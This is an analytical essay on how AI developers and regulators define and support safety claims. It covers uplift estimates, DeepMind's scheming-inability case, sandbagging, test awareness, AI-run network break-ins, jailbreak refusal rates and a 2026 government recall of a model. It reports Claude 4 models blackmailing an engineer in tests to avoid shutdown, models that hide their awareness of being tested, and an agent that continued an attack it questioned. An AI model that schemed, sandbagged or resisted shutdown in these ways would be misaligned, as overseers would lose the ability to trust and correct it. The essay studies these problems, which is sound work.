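3. Work on safety can stop, at least for a time, once the remaining risk is tolerable. Security against an adversary who adapts has no such natural end.

Singhal classifies the company frameworks as security on each count. The developer picks the thresholds, the tests check whether the model stays within its limits, and the developer decides when its safeguards are good enough. For example, Meta's framework allows work to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta itself decides which levels are acceptable.

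The point about who sets the standard is persuasive, and the text of SB 53 supports it. The contrast in scope is less clear, because the EU Code requires providers to consider the software around the model as well as the model itself. The claim that security has no end is weaker still. The Code describes one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A company could test its defences against that attacker, which it did not choose, and reach a result. Singhal grants that security can have acceptance criteria but objects that the owner chooses them. If regulators instead chose criteria that reflect the risk the public will tolerate, a claim about a model's limits could become part of an argument for safety in Singhal's sense.

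### Harms that the lists leave out

Defining safety by catastrophes may also leave out the harms that most worry ordinary users. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. Other families have sued the company over suicides and delusions. OpenAI introduced parental controls later in 2025. If the allegations are true, the chatbot was unsafe in a way unrelated to catastrophes such as a nerve agent attack.

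A suicide that a chatbot encouraged would not count under SB 53, because it is one death and the chatbot would not usually have done any of the things on the law's list. Even 200 suicides that a chatbot contributed to in 200 separate conversations would not count, because the law's threshold of more than 50 people applies to each incident separately. The EU definition is broader, because the Code lists public mental health among the further risks that companies must consider, along with discrimination, privacy and sexual images made without consent.

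Some people think the word "safety" has only recently been stretched to include such harms. Psychologists call it "concept creep" when words for harm, such as "bullying", gradually come to cover milder cases and new kinds of case. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Fearnley and Habli take the traditional view in safety engineering as their baseline and find that "AI safety" has spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as low mood or dependence on a chatbot.

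Fearnley and Habli include death and severe psychological injury in the traditional meaning of safety, so a lawsuit that calls a chatbot unsafe because it encouraged a suicide is using the word in its traditional sense. They treat extinction caused by a superintelligent AI as one of the newer additions. A law that covers only catastrophes therefore leaves out some harms that the traditional engineering concept includes, such as a single suicide, and adds a concern with models that escape control.

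Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the change is good overall. They think a broader meaning could improve safety cases, because their writers would have to specify which harm they mean and for whom they have reduced it. They also describe disputes between researchers who work on different harms. After a government summit on AI safety in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

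Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. Bias, loss of privacy and misinformation would then belong to the field as much as bioterrorism does. Their practical reason is that a field's boundaries affect who gets listened to as an expert when governments make policy. They also argue that people should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, without first deciding whether the harm counts as a safety issue.

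This is a good argument against letting people who study catastrophes reserve the word "safety" for their own subject. It doesn't count against naming one harm at a time, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a field of research, not what a developer should claim about a model. A medical researcher can study every disease and still run a trial of a drug for one of them. A claim that covered all harms at once would be close to the sweeping reading of "safe model", which is false of almost anything useful. The danger is in calling a model "safe" after testing it for only one harm. If a company's model passes a test for weapons and the company announces that it is "safe", parents may reasonably think that the company has checked how it talks to a depressed teenager.

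The remedy is to name that harm too. A developer could claim that its chatbot does not encourage suicide or supply a method when a user has said that they want to die, with a stated limit on how often it may fail. This is easier to test than a claim about biological weapons, because the dangerous behaviour is in the conversation and testers can play the user. The tests still need to cover a range of settings, because some people hint at their distress over weeks without stating it, and a test that used only explicit statements would miss them.

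### What "materially contribute" means

Naming an outcome also does not specify how a model must be connected to it. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act set a fairly demanding test for harms that another person inflicted. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of those activities, and reasonable precautions had to have been available. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amendment removed this language, so New York and California now both use what it calls a broad standard. *The Frontier Act*, a US House bill, also uses the phrase "materially contribute", in its exclusion for harms that involve other software.

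A made-up example shows how much depends on the reading. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a weapon. Let p₀ be each person's chance of success with the best other means available, and p₁ the chance when they also have the model:

p₀ = 2%, p₁ = 3%

uplift = p₁ − p₀ = 1 percentage point

About 30 people then succeed instead of 20. If the model never turns a success into a failure, it made the difference in 10 of the 30 attacks, but nobody may be able to tell which 10. For any one attack, the chance that it needed the model is:

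(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1/3

The model added 10 attacks, but a court would not arrive at that number under either of two tests. If it counted only attacks that would probably have failed without the model, it would count none of the 30. If it counted any real help as a material contribution, it might count all 30, provided every attacker had used the model heavily.

A claim made before release can avoid this problem, because it doesn't have to explain any particular attack. The developer can claim that uplift stays below a stated limit u for every kind of attacker in S:

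for every s in S, p₁(m, s) − p₀(s) ≤ u

The limit is a judgment about acceptable risk, but the quantity on the left has a definite meaning, even though it is hard to measure. It also gives the developer a way to answer the critics' example from biology.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, an attacker asks mostly ordinary questions, such as why a cell culture keeps dying, so a model that never helped attackers would have to refuse students too. An uplift claim doesn't require the model to sort requests by intent. Researchers could recruit people with a given level of training, give them all internet access and half of them the model as well, and set harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. The difference in success between the groups would be evidence about uplift, regardless of what the model refused. It is harder to determine whether such evidence can support a claim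 about every realistic setting.

A test that counts refusals could rank a more dangerous model as the safer one. One model might answer every question about cell cultures and add almost nothing to a user's ability to make a biological weapon, because textbooks explain the subject well and the real obstacle is getting hold of a pathogen. Another model might refuse every question that mentions weapons and still provide a large uplift, because its advice on ordinary techniques gets novices past the point where they would otherwise give up.

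The laws' exclusions for public information work less well here. SB 1047 excluded information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. The forum post *My takes on SB 1047* objects that the phrase is unclear, because the "ordinary person" of injury law knows little more than that ice makes roads slippery. The bill's test depends on what such a person could find rather than what they already know, but it doesn't specify how long they would have to look or how much they would have to understand. SB 53 instead excludes information that is available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". This wording is better suited to a chatbot that draws on 40 published papers to solve one user's problem, since each fact may be public while the tailored answer exists nowhere else. However, a court could still consider each fact separately and exclude the whole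 answer.

Uplift also depends on who the attackers are. The EU Code mentions both lowering the barriers for people who could not otherwise attack and increasing the damage an attack can do. A trial with novices provides evidence about the first but could miss a model that helps a trained virologist make a pathogen spread faster.

Finally, someone has to decide what "other means" includes. The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 compared a model with having no model of its class at all, and SB 53 does not exempt information just because another general-purpose model also supplies it. Narayanan and Kapoor's marginal risk includes existing models in the comparison, which makes sense for a developer asking what its own release would change. But if every developer did this, small increases could add up. Ten releases that each raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth of its previous value would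 take it from 2% to about 5.2%, although no single release added as much as half a percentage point. A regulator that wanted to limit the total increase would have to keep the baseline fixed.

A developer that makes an uplift claim still faces a conflict between preventing harm and being useful. If a trial showed that ordinary advice on cell cultures gave novices a dangerous advantage, the developer would have to either give up the claim or withhold that advice from people whose identity and work it had not checked, including many honest students.

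## Claims meant to hold in every realistic setting

An uplift trial might include a hundred volunteers, but the claim it supports covers every attacker in S. The same gap exists for any harm developers name, because they cannot test a model with every user, tool and set of instructions. They can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that it does not tend to cause it, or that safeguards will prevent it. None of these arguments requires a list of the model's uses, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

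### Inability claims

An inability claim is a claim that a model lacks the capability to cause or enable a named harm in any realistic setting. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain that, roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would usually succeed when it tried. A user cannot give a model a capability by lying to it, so an inability claim avoids the problem in the phishing example.

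Testers can support such a claim without trying every setting. They choose one that favours the attacker more than any realistic setting would, with skilled people, good tools, plenty of time and no filters or refusals. Call this setting s*, and let P(m, s) be the chance that model m does the harmful task in setting s. The argument then has two premises:

1. P(m, s) ≤ P(m, s*) for every s in S
2. P(m, s*) is close to zero

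If both premises are true, P(m, s) is close to zero throughout S. Tests provide evidence only for the second. The first is a judgment that nobody in S will do better than the testers, and it is false if a user later writes a better prompt or connects a better tool. Testers can also be wrong about the second premise if the model deliberately does badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

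### Google DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for an inability claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's general-purpose models. The claim was that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming against its developers. An outside team of six people spent three months reviewing the case, each for about a day a week, and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. On their account, the argument has roughly this form:

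1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and DeepMind did not have to prove that Gemini's aims were good, which would have been much harder. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and releasing its tests, but they doubted both premises.

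DeepMind supports the first premise mostly by analogy with its staff. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers reply with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both disasters required only access to a powerful channel and a failure of the usual checks, without any stealth.

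The Knight Capital example is the weaker of the two because its losses fall below $1 billion, the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were honest mistakes, whereas DeepMind's premise concerns deliberate sabotage. But a model with the right access could disguise one harmful change as a mistake, which probably takes less skill than deceiving colleagues for months. The CrowdStrike case is therefore a good reason to doubt that a saboteur would need to be as stealthy as a top human.

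For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely DeepMind's test results would be if Gemini lacked an ability than if it had it:

P(results | Gemini lacks the ability) / P(results | Gemini has the ability)

The evidence of inability would range from almost none at a ratio near 1 to strong at a ratio far above 1. The reviewers thought any exact figure would be too subjective, so they gave verdicts in words. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

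Sandbagging is one reason for the difference. A model with excellent stealth might deliberately fail a test of stealth, which would raise the denominator and bring the ratio closer to 1. DeepMind could answer that a model needs situational awareness to recognise such a test and that Gemini lacks it, but the evidence that Gemini lacks it comes from the same kind of test. The reviewers conclude that behavioural tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision.

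The unclear scope of the case is an equally serious problem. It was unclear whether "the model" included tools or long-term memory, which could let Gemini do things it otherwise cannot. "Internal deployment" might mean a small research group or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. DeepMind also left "severe harm" undefined, having written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. In the notation used earlier, m, S and h* were all incompletely specified, so nobody could say exactly what evidence would disprove the claim.

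DeepMind may have meant the case as a research exercise, in which case these gaps matter less. The reviewers could not establish whether the case played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also consider the gaps typical of the field rather than specific to one company.

### How inability claims expire

DeepMind gave no expiry date for its case. The reviewers pointed out that situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers are trying to add an ability that the case relies on the model lacking. They wanted DeepMind to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

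Abilities can change greatly from one model to the next. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an example in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes tests on its hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, after an unrelated technical fault stopped one run.

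The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model started on a machine that could reach the network, but without login details. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI planted no weaknesses and gave the models no guidance beyond the goal. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

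Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but neither people nor AI systems responded to signs of an attack.
- One Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment.
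- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the first stage of the break-in.

Success on an easy test is weaker evidence that a model could do the same in a realistic setting, while failure is stronger evidence that it couldn't. Astra's success therefore doesn't establish that it could break into a company whose security staff were watching. Sol's failures are more informative, provided that the router mistake helped it too, because it failed even without safeguards or active defenders in its way. But AISI says that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, so the failures don't show that Sol would fail with that kind of help.

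The claim "GPT-5.6 Sol cannot break into this network under these conditions" is as well supported as it was before Astra existed, but the broader claim that OpenAI's models cannot do it no longer holds. Developers sometimes rely on broader claims like this between tests. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's documentation assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next scheduled test will not reach the dangerous level itself.

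OpenAI had already stopped relying on an inability claim for Astra. Under the company's framework, a model is at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including Sol, at the lower "High" level, but announced before Astra's release that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra. The company no longer had enough evidence to say that Astra lacked these abilities, though it did not claim that Astra had them.

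Even "well-protected" is open to interpretation. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI can both be right, because they used different targets. Irregular also found that Astra and Sol were about equally good at avoiding detection, with average success rates of 52% and 51%. That skill matters much less on a network that nobody monitors, which may help explain why Astra did so well in AISI's test.

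The pace of progress gives a rough idea of how long an inability claim might last. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete, usually measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Suppose a developer treats tasks of some length as dangerous, and its best model can manage only tasks k times shorter. If the length doubles every d months, its next models will reach the dangerous length after:

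d × log₂(k) months

A fourfold margin would then last 9.4 months. At the 8-month doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, it would have lasted 16 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that two models released after the February estimate substantially exceeded both trends. Outside review uses up some of the margin too. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the tasks would become more than 50% longer during a three-month review like the one of DeepMind's case.

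### Propensity claims

A propensity claim is about what a model tends to do. It matters most once a model is capable of harm, and it can cover cases where nobody asks for anything harmful, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that can guide someone in developing a biological weapon but does not.

Tendencies are harder to test than abilities because there is no obvious equivalent of s*. Testers can make a task easier until they are fairly sure nobody will make it easier still, but they cannot rank settings in advance by how much each would tempt a model to misbehave. A model might refuse to commit blackmail in a dramatic scenario and then delete a colleague's files during a routine clean-up job. Testers therefore have to generalise about a model's tendencies from a sample of settings.

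Many developers and researchers take that sample from questionnaires. In one well-known test, a model is told that it is babysitting and asked to choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that inferring safety in real use from such answers requires assuming both that a model will act as it answered once software lets it use tools and take actions, and that its behaviour in the situations tested will carry over to others it meets.

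They mainly challenge the first assumption, by comparing two invented inputs. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a short paragraph saying that its company will retire it tomorrow, that it could secretly copy itself, and that it must say whether it will. An agent in the same position would see a mass of office material, including lunch plans, a fire safety policy and jokes about a rival company, with the news of its replacement in one cheerful email. It would have to work out what the email meant for it, and nobody would present copying itself as an option. It could also act over many steps, each affecting the next, whereas the questionnaire ends after one answer.

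These differences show that the behaviour could diverge, but not how often it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question open. But one agent in the Hugging Face break-in questioned whether the attack was authorised and then carried on, so a model can describe a rule sensibly while breaking it. Questionnaires can still be useful for narrower purposes, such as measuring how well a model predicts people's moral judgments.

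### How far good behaviour carries over

Anthropic ran into both assumptions when it tried to correct its Claude 4 models. In tests with fictional scenarios, some of these models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this happened mainly because nearly all the harmlessness training had consisted of conversations without tools. That training worked for chat but not for agents.

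The researchers first tried the most direct remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests. This cut its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much material it fell to about 1%. However, training of this kind did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered other situations, so the tests could no longer detect the wider problem.

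Training worked better when the researchers used material quite different from the tests, conversations they wrote in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This material matched the best result on the tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in an older version of the separate audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

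These experiments count both for and against the argument about questionnaires. Training in chat had failed to produce good behaviour in agents, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would expect. But training on the advice conversations, which also contained no tools, greatly improved behaviour in tests that did involve tools. Training in conversation can therefore carry over to a model's actions, but a developer has to check whether it has.

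Other results from Anthropic are mixed on how well alignment training generalises. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in audits made up of longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues tackled one fault at a time and then looked for the same fault elsewhere, which is easier than giving a model a good character that holds everywhere. A claim that a model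 rarely lies to users is therefore likely to be easier to support than a claim that it is honest.

### Models that recognise tests

A propensity test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model can tell that it is a test. Let r be the share of test cases that the model recognises, a its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and b its rate in the rest:

measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, misbehaves 8% of the time otherwise, and recognises 95% of tests. The measured rate is then 0.4%. If, in ordinary use, the model rarely thinks it is being tested, the real rate will be close to 8%, about 20 times as high.

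In 2025, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, to train models to reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that this reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But OpenAI and Apollo also found that the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and that this awareness made covert actions less likely. They could not rule out that test awareness explained part of the improvement.

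Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% in Anthropic's tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind researchers, describes how Anthropic's staff then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. That is not the true rate either, because the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested and may have disturbed its behaviour in other ways. But the increase makes the 0% useless as evidence about ordinary use.

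Developers could once hope to catch such cases by reading a model's written reasoning, where it might mention that it was in a test, but this is becoming less reliable. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not write this down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found them using a pair of models, as reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns a snapshot of Claude's internal activity into a description in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the snapshot. But training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers used other methods to check their findings.

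Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Some of Anthropic's monitoring now uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence.

### A risk report with stated limits

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports show how a developer can make a propensity claim without promising too much. In its 2025 pilot report, the company concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that its models would act on misaligned aims of their own and thereby contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It based this on moderate confidence that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and on doubts that the model could carry out complex sabotage undetected. According to the reviewers of DeepMind's case, the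 nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed both that report and a later one on Claude Opus 4.6.

The claim specifies a kind of harm and a set of models at a particular time, and it excludes harm that a user asks for. It combines an argument about the models' tendencies with one about their limited abilities. If a model had worse goals than Anthropic thought, its limited abilities would still provide some protection. That protection weakens as models become more capable, and the claim then depends more on evidence about tendencies, which is harder to obtain. Because "very low" is not a number, readers have to judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

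### Safeguard claims

A safeguard claim is a claim that measures such as refusals, filters and monitoring will keep people from using a capable model for harm. When OpenAI could no longer rule out the "Critical" level for Astra, its case for releasing the model had to rest mainly on such claims. AISI's result is not evidence against them, because the institute had switched the safeguards off to find out what the models could do.

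A safeguard claim usually concerns a whole system, not just a model. Trained refusals are part of the model, but filters, monitoring and account restrictions are not. OpenAI uses both kinds of safeguard, and says its monitoring covers everything Astra does in a task, including its written reasoning. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from users the company thinks may be high-risk. Two people can therefore send Astra the same request and get different answers, so anyone reporting a refusal rate has to specify the kind of account.

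The evidence comes mostly from people and programs trying to defeat the safeguards. In one set of tests, which used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be:

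1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts are not independent, and some requests may never succeed no matter how often someone repeats them. The calculation also leaves out monitoring, which could lead OpenAI to block the account before the tenth attempt. So the refusal rate of one layer is a poor measure of the risk from the whole system. A better test would measure how far a determined attacker gets before the company stops them.

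OpenAI also checks that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. These checks can show that an old weakness has not returned, but they provide less evidence about jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. How well monitoring works also depends on the model. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than Sol's, so this safeguard may have weakened even though Astra's refusals became stronger.

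Safeguard claims no longer hold once someone removes the safeguards. A thief who copied Astra's weights would immediately escape the monitoring and account restrictions, and could then fine-tune away the refusals. A safeguard claim about a closed model therefore needs a supporting claim about the company's security. AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of its safeguards. A safeguard claim about a published model can cover only people who leave the safeguards in place, which people who want to cause harm seldom do.

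A safeguard claim can also remain true but become less important. AISI describes the gap between the best closed models and models with published weights as a period in which defenders can prepare. Once a model with published weights can do what Astra does, an attacker who cannot get past Astra's safeguards can use that model instead. Astra's safeguards would still work but would prevent fewer attacks.

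### Is testing the finished model enough?

Inability tests, propensity tests and attempts to defeat safeguards mostly take place once a model exists. Feakins and colleagues object that in the industries from which AI developers borrowed the safety case, engineers start writing one when they begin a design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". In their view, the safety cases AI developers and their allies have sketched amount to a claim that nobody found a problem before release.

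They also find faults in how the arguments are constructed. One published sketch supports the claim that a system poses "no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without the argument that should connect the two. In their own example, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the developer would have to show sufficient controls at each stage: filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, checking who gets access, and monitoring use after release. Someone with the authority to accept any remaining risk would then have to do so openly.

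Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the main frameworks that Feakins and colleagues criticise, partly answer the criticism. They deliberately focus on decisions about deployment and say that others could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing to train a model. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but think that separating the stages obscures how they affect one another. They also reject the reply that advanced AI is too new for older methods, though they expect that some of those methods, such as mathematical proof of a program's behaviour, will be difficult to apply to large models.

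A stronger reply is that AI developers have less choice, because they discover most of a model's abilities only after training. An inability claim has to rest largely on tests of the finished model, however careful the earlier work was. The criticism has more force for safeguards. Suppose one developer removes detailed material on weapons from the training data and also trains its model to refuse, while another only trains its model to refuse. Both models might refuse equally often in tests, but a thief who removed the refusals would get dangerous knowledge from the second model and much less from the first. A safety case based only on refusal rates would not reflect this difference.

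## How much risk is acceptable, and the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

Suppose everyone agreed that releasing a certain model would lead to about one extra major cyberattack on a bank every 2,000 years. Regulators could not decide whether to call the model safe by testing it more, because the answer depends on how much risk is acceptable.

Choosing a threshold is a social decision, as Habli argues, and it involves weighing the risk against the burden of reducing it. Companies and regulators make this choice even when they don't state it. A company that releases a model has accepted whatever risk comes with it, and a regulator who insists on no risk has set the threshold at zero.

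### Limits in industry and aviation

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its thresholds in 2001. As a rule, the HSE considers a risk intolerable if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year. For members of the public, such as people who live near a chemical plant, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below about 1 in 1,000,000, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable for both groups. In between, companies have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

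The tenfold difference between the two limits reflects a judgment about how much risk a company may impose on people who don't work for it. The difference cannot come from measurement, because death is no worse for a neighbour than for an employee.

Regulators of large airliners in the United States and Europe set a limit for each kind of catastrophic failure, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill many of the people on board. The limit is about one in a billion per hour of flight. It came from a short calculation. Older airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an airliner could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways:

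10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, for each kind of failure

The accident rates were measured, the figure of 100 was an assumed round number, and the standard of "no worse than before" was a decision about how much risk passengers should accept.

None of the AI laws compared earlier sets a limit like these. California's SB 53 specifies the size of a catastrophe, such as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, but describes its probability only as a "foreseeable and material risk". The HSE, by contrast, considers the risk at an industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident there killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Two AI developers with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions under SB 53 if one took "material" to mean 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000.

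Company frameworks mostly use words rather than numbers to describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they call for. xAI's August 2025 framework was a partial exception. It required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests in the company's tests, but someone would still have to work out how much harm that pass mark allows.

Leaving the numbers out is defensible. Aviation regulators could start from a long record of accidents, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes, and the chance of a deliberate attack depends on what attackers want as well as on the model. A precise limit might only encourage people to invent estimates. Still, every decision to release or withdraw a model implies some threshold, and in June 2026 the US government and Anthropic argued over a threshold that nobody had written down.

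### The release and the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

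Before the launch, the US government, AISI and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic test Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had also warned that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

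Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US treasury secretary about it on 11 June. Jassy added that other companies' models worried him too.

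Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, while a source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes, with no details of the threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get the government's approval before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

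The government had used export controls. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that these controls were never designed for AI systems that the public can already use online. Congress had not passed a law on when the government could recall a model, so neither side had a statutory standard to cite.

### Two standards for the same facts

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on 13 June, saying that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. Sacks also rejected the suggestion that the jailbreak was minor. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic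 that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his argument that it is hard to call a bypass minor if it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow, that it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other public models, and that recalling a model over it "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Later tests supported the second objection. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

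Officials could accept those results and still want Fable 5 withdrawn. Nolan reports that one official considered other models on the market less of a threat because they had not reached Mythos's level of capability. On this view, the same bypass matters more in Fable than in Haiku, because another, broader bypass could expose far more dangerous abilities in Fable.

The administration's standard was roughly that a model as capable as Mythos must not stay on general release while someone knows of an unfixed way around its safeguards. Anthropic's was roughly that the model may stay on release unless a known bypass gives attackers substantially more than they already have. On 12 June, Fable 5 failed the first standard and, if Anthropic's tests were right, passed the second. Both sides agreed that jailbreaks were foreseeable. Anthropic had said so at the launch and considered them a normal condition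 of releasing any model, but an official who spoke to Axios blamed the company for releasing Fable 5 despite expecting them.

Anthropic's third objection is about the consequences of a strict threshold, so it is not evidence that Fable 5 was safe. It is relevant to where the threshold should be set, although Anthropic was not a neutral judge of those consequences, since it had sales at stake and was preparing a stock market listing. The objection was also somewhat exaggerated, because the administration meant to apply its standard only to models at Mythos's level. But Anthropic's rivals were affected too. In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

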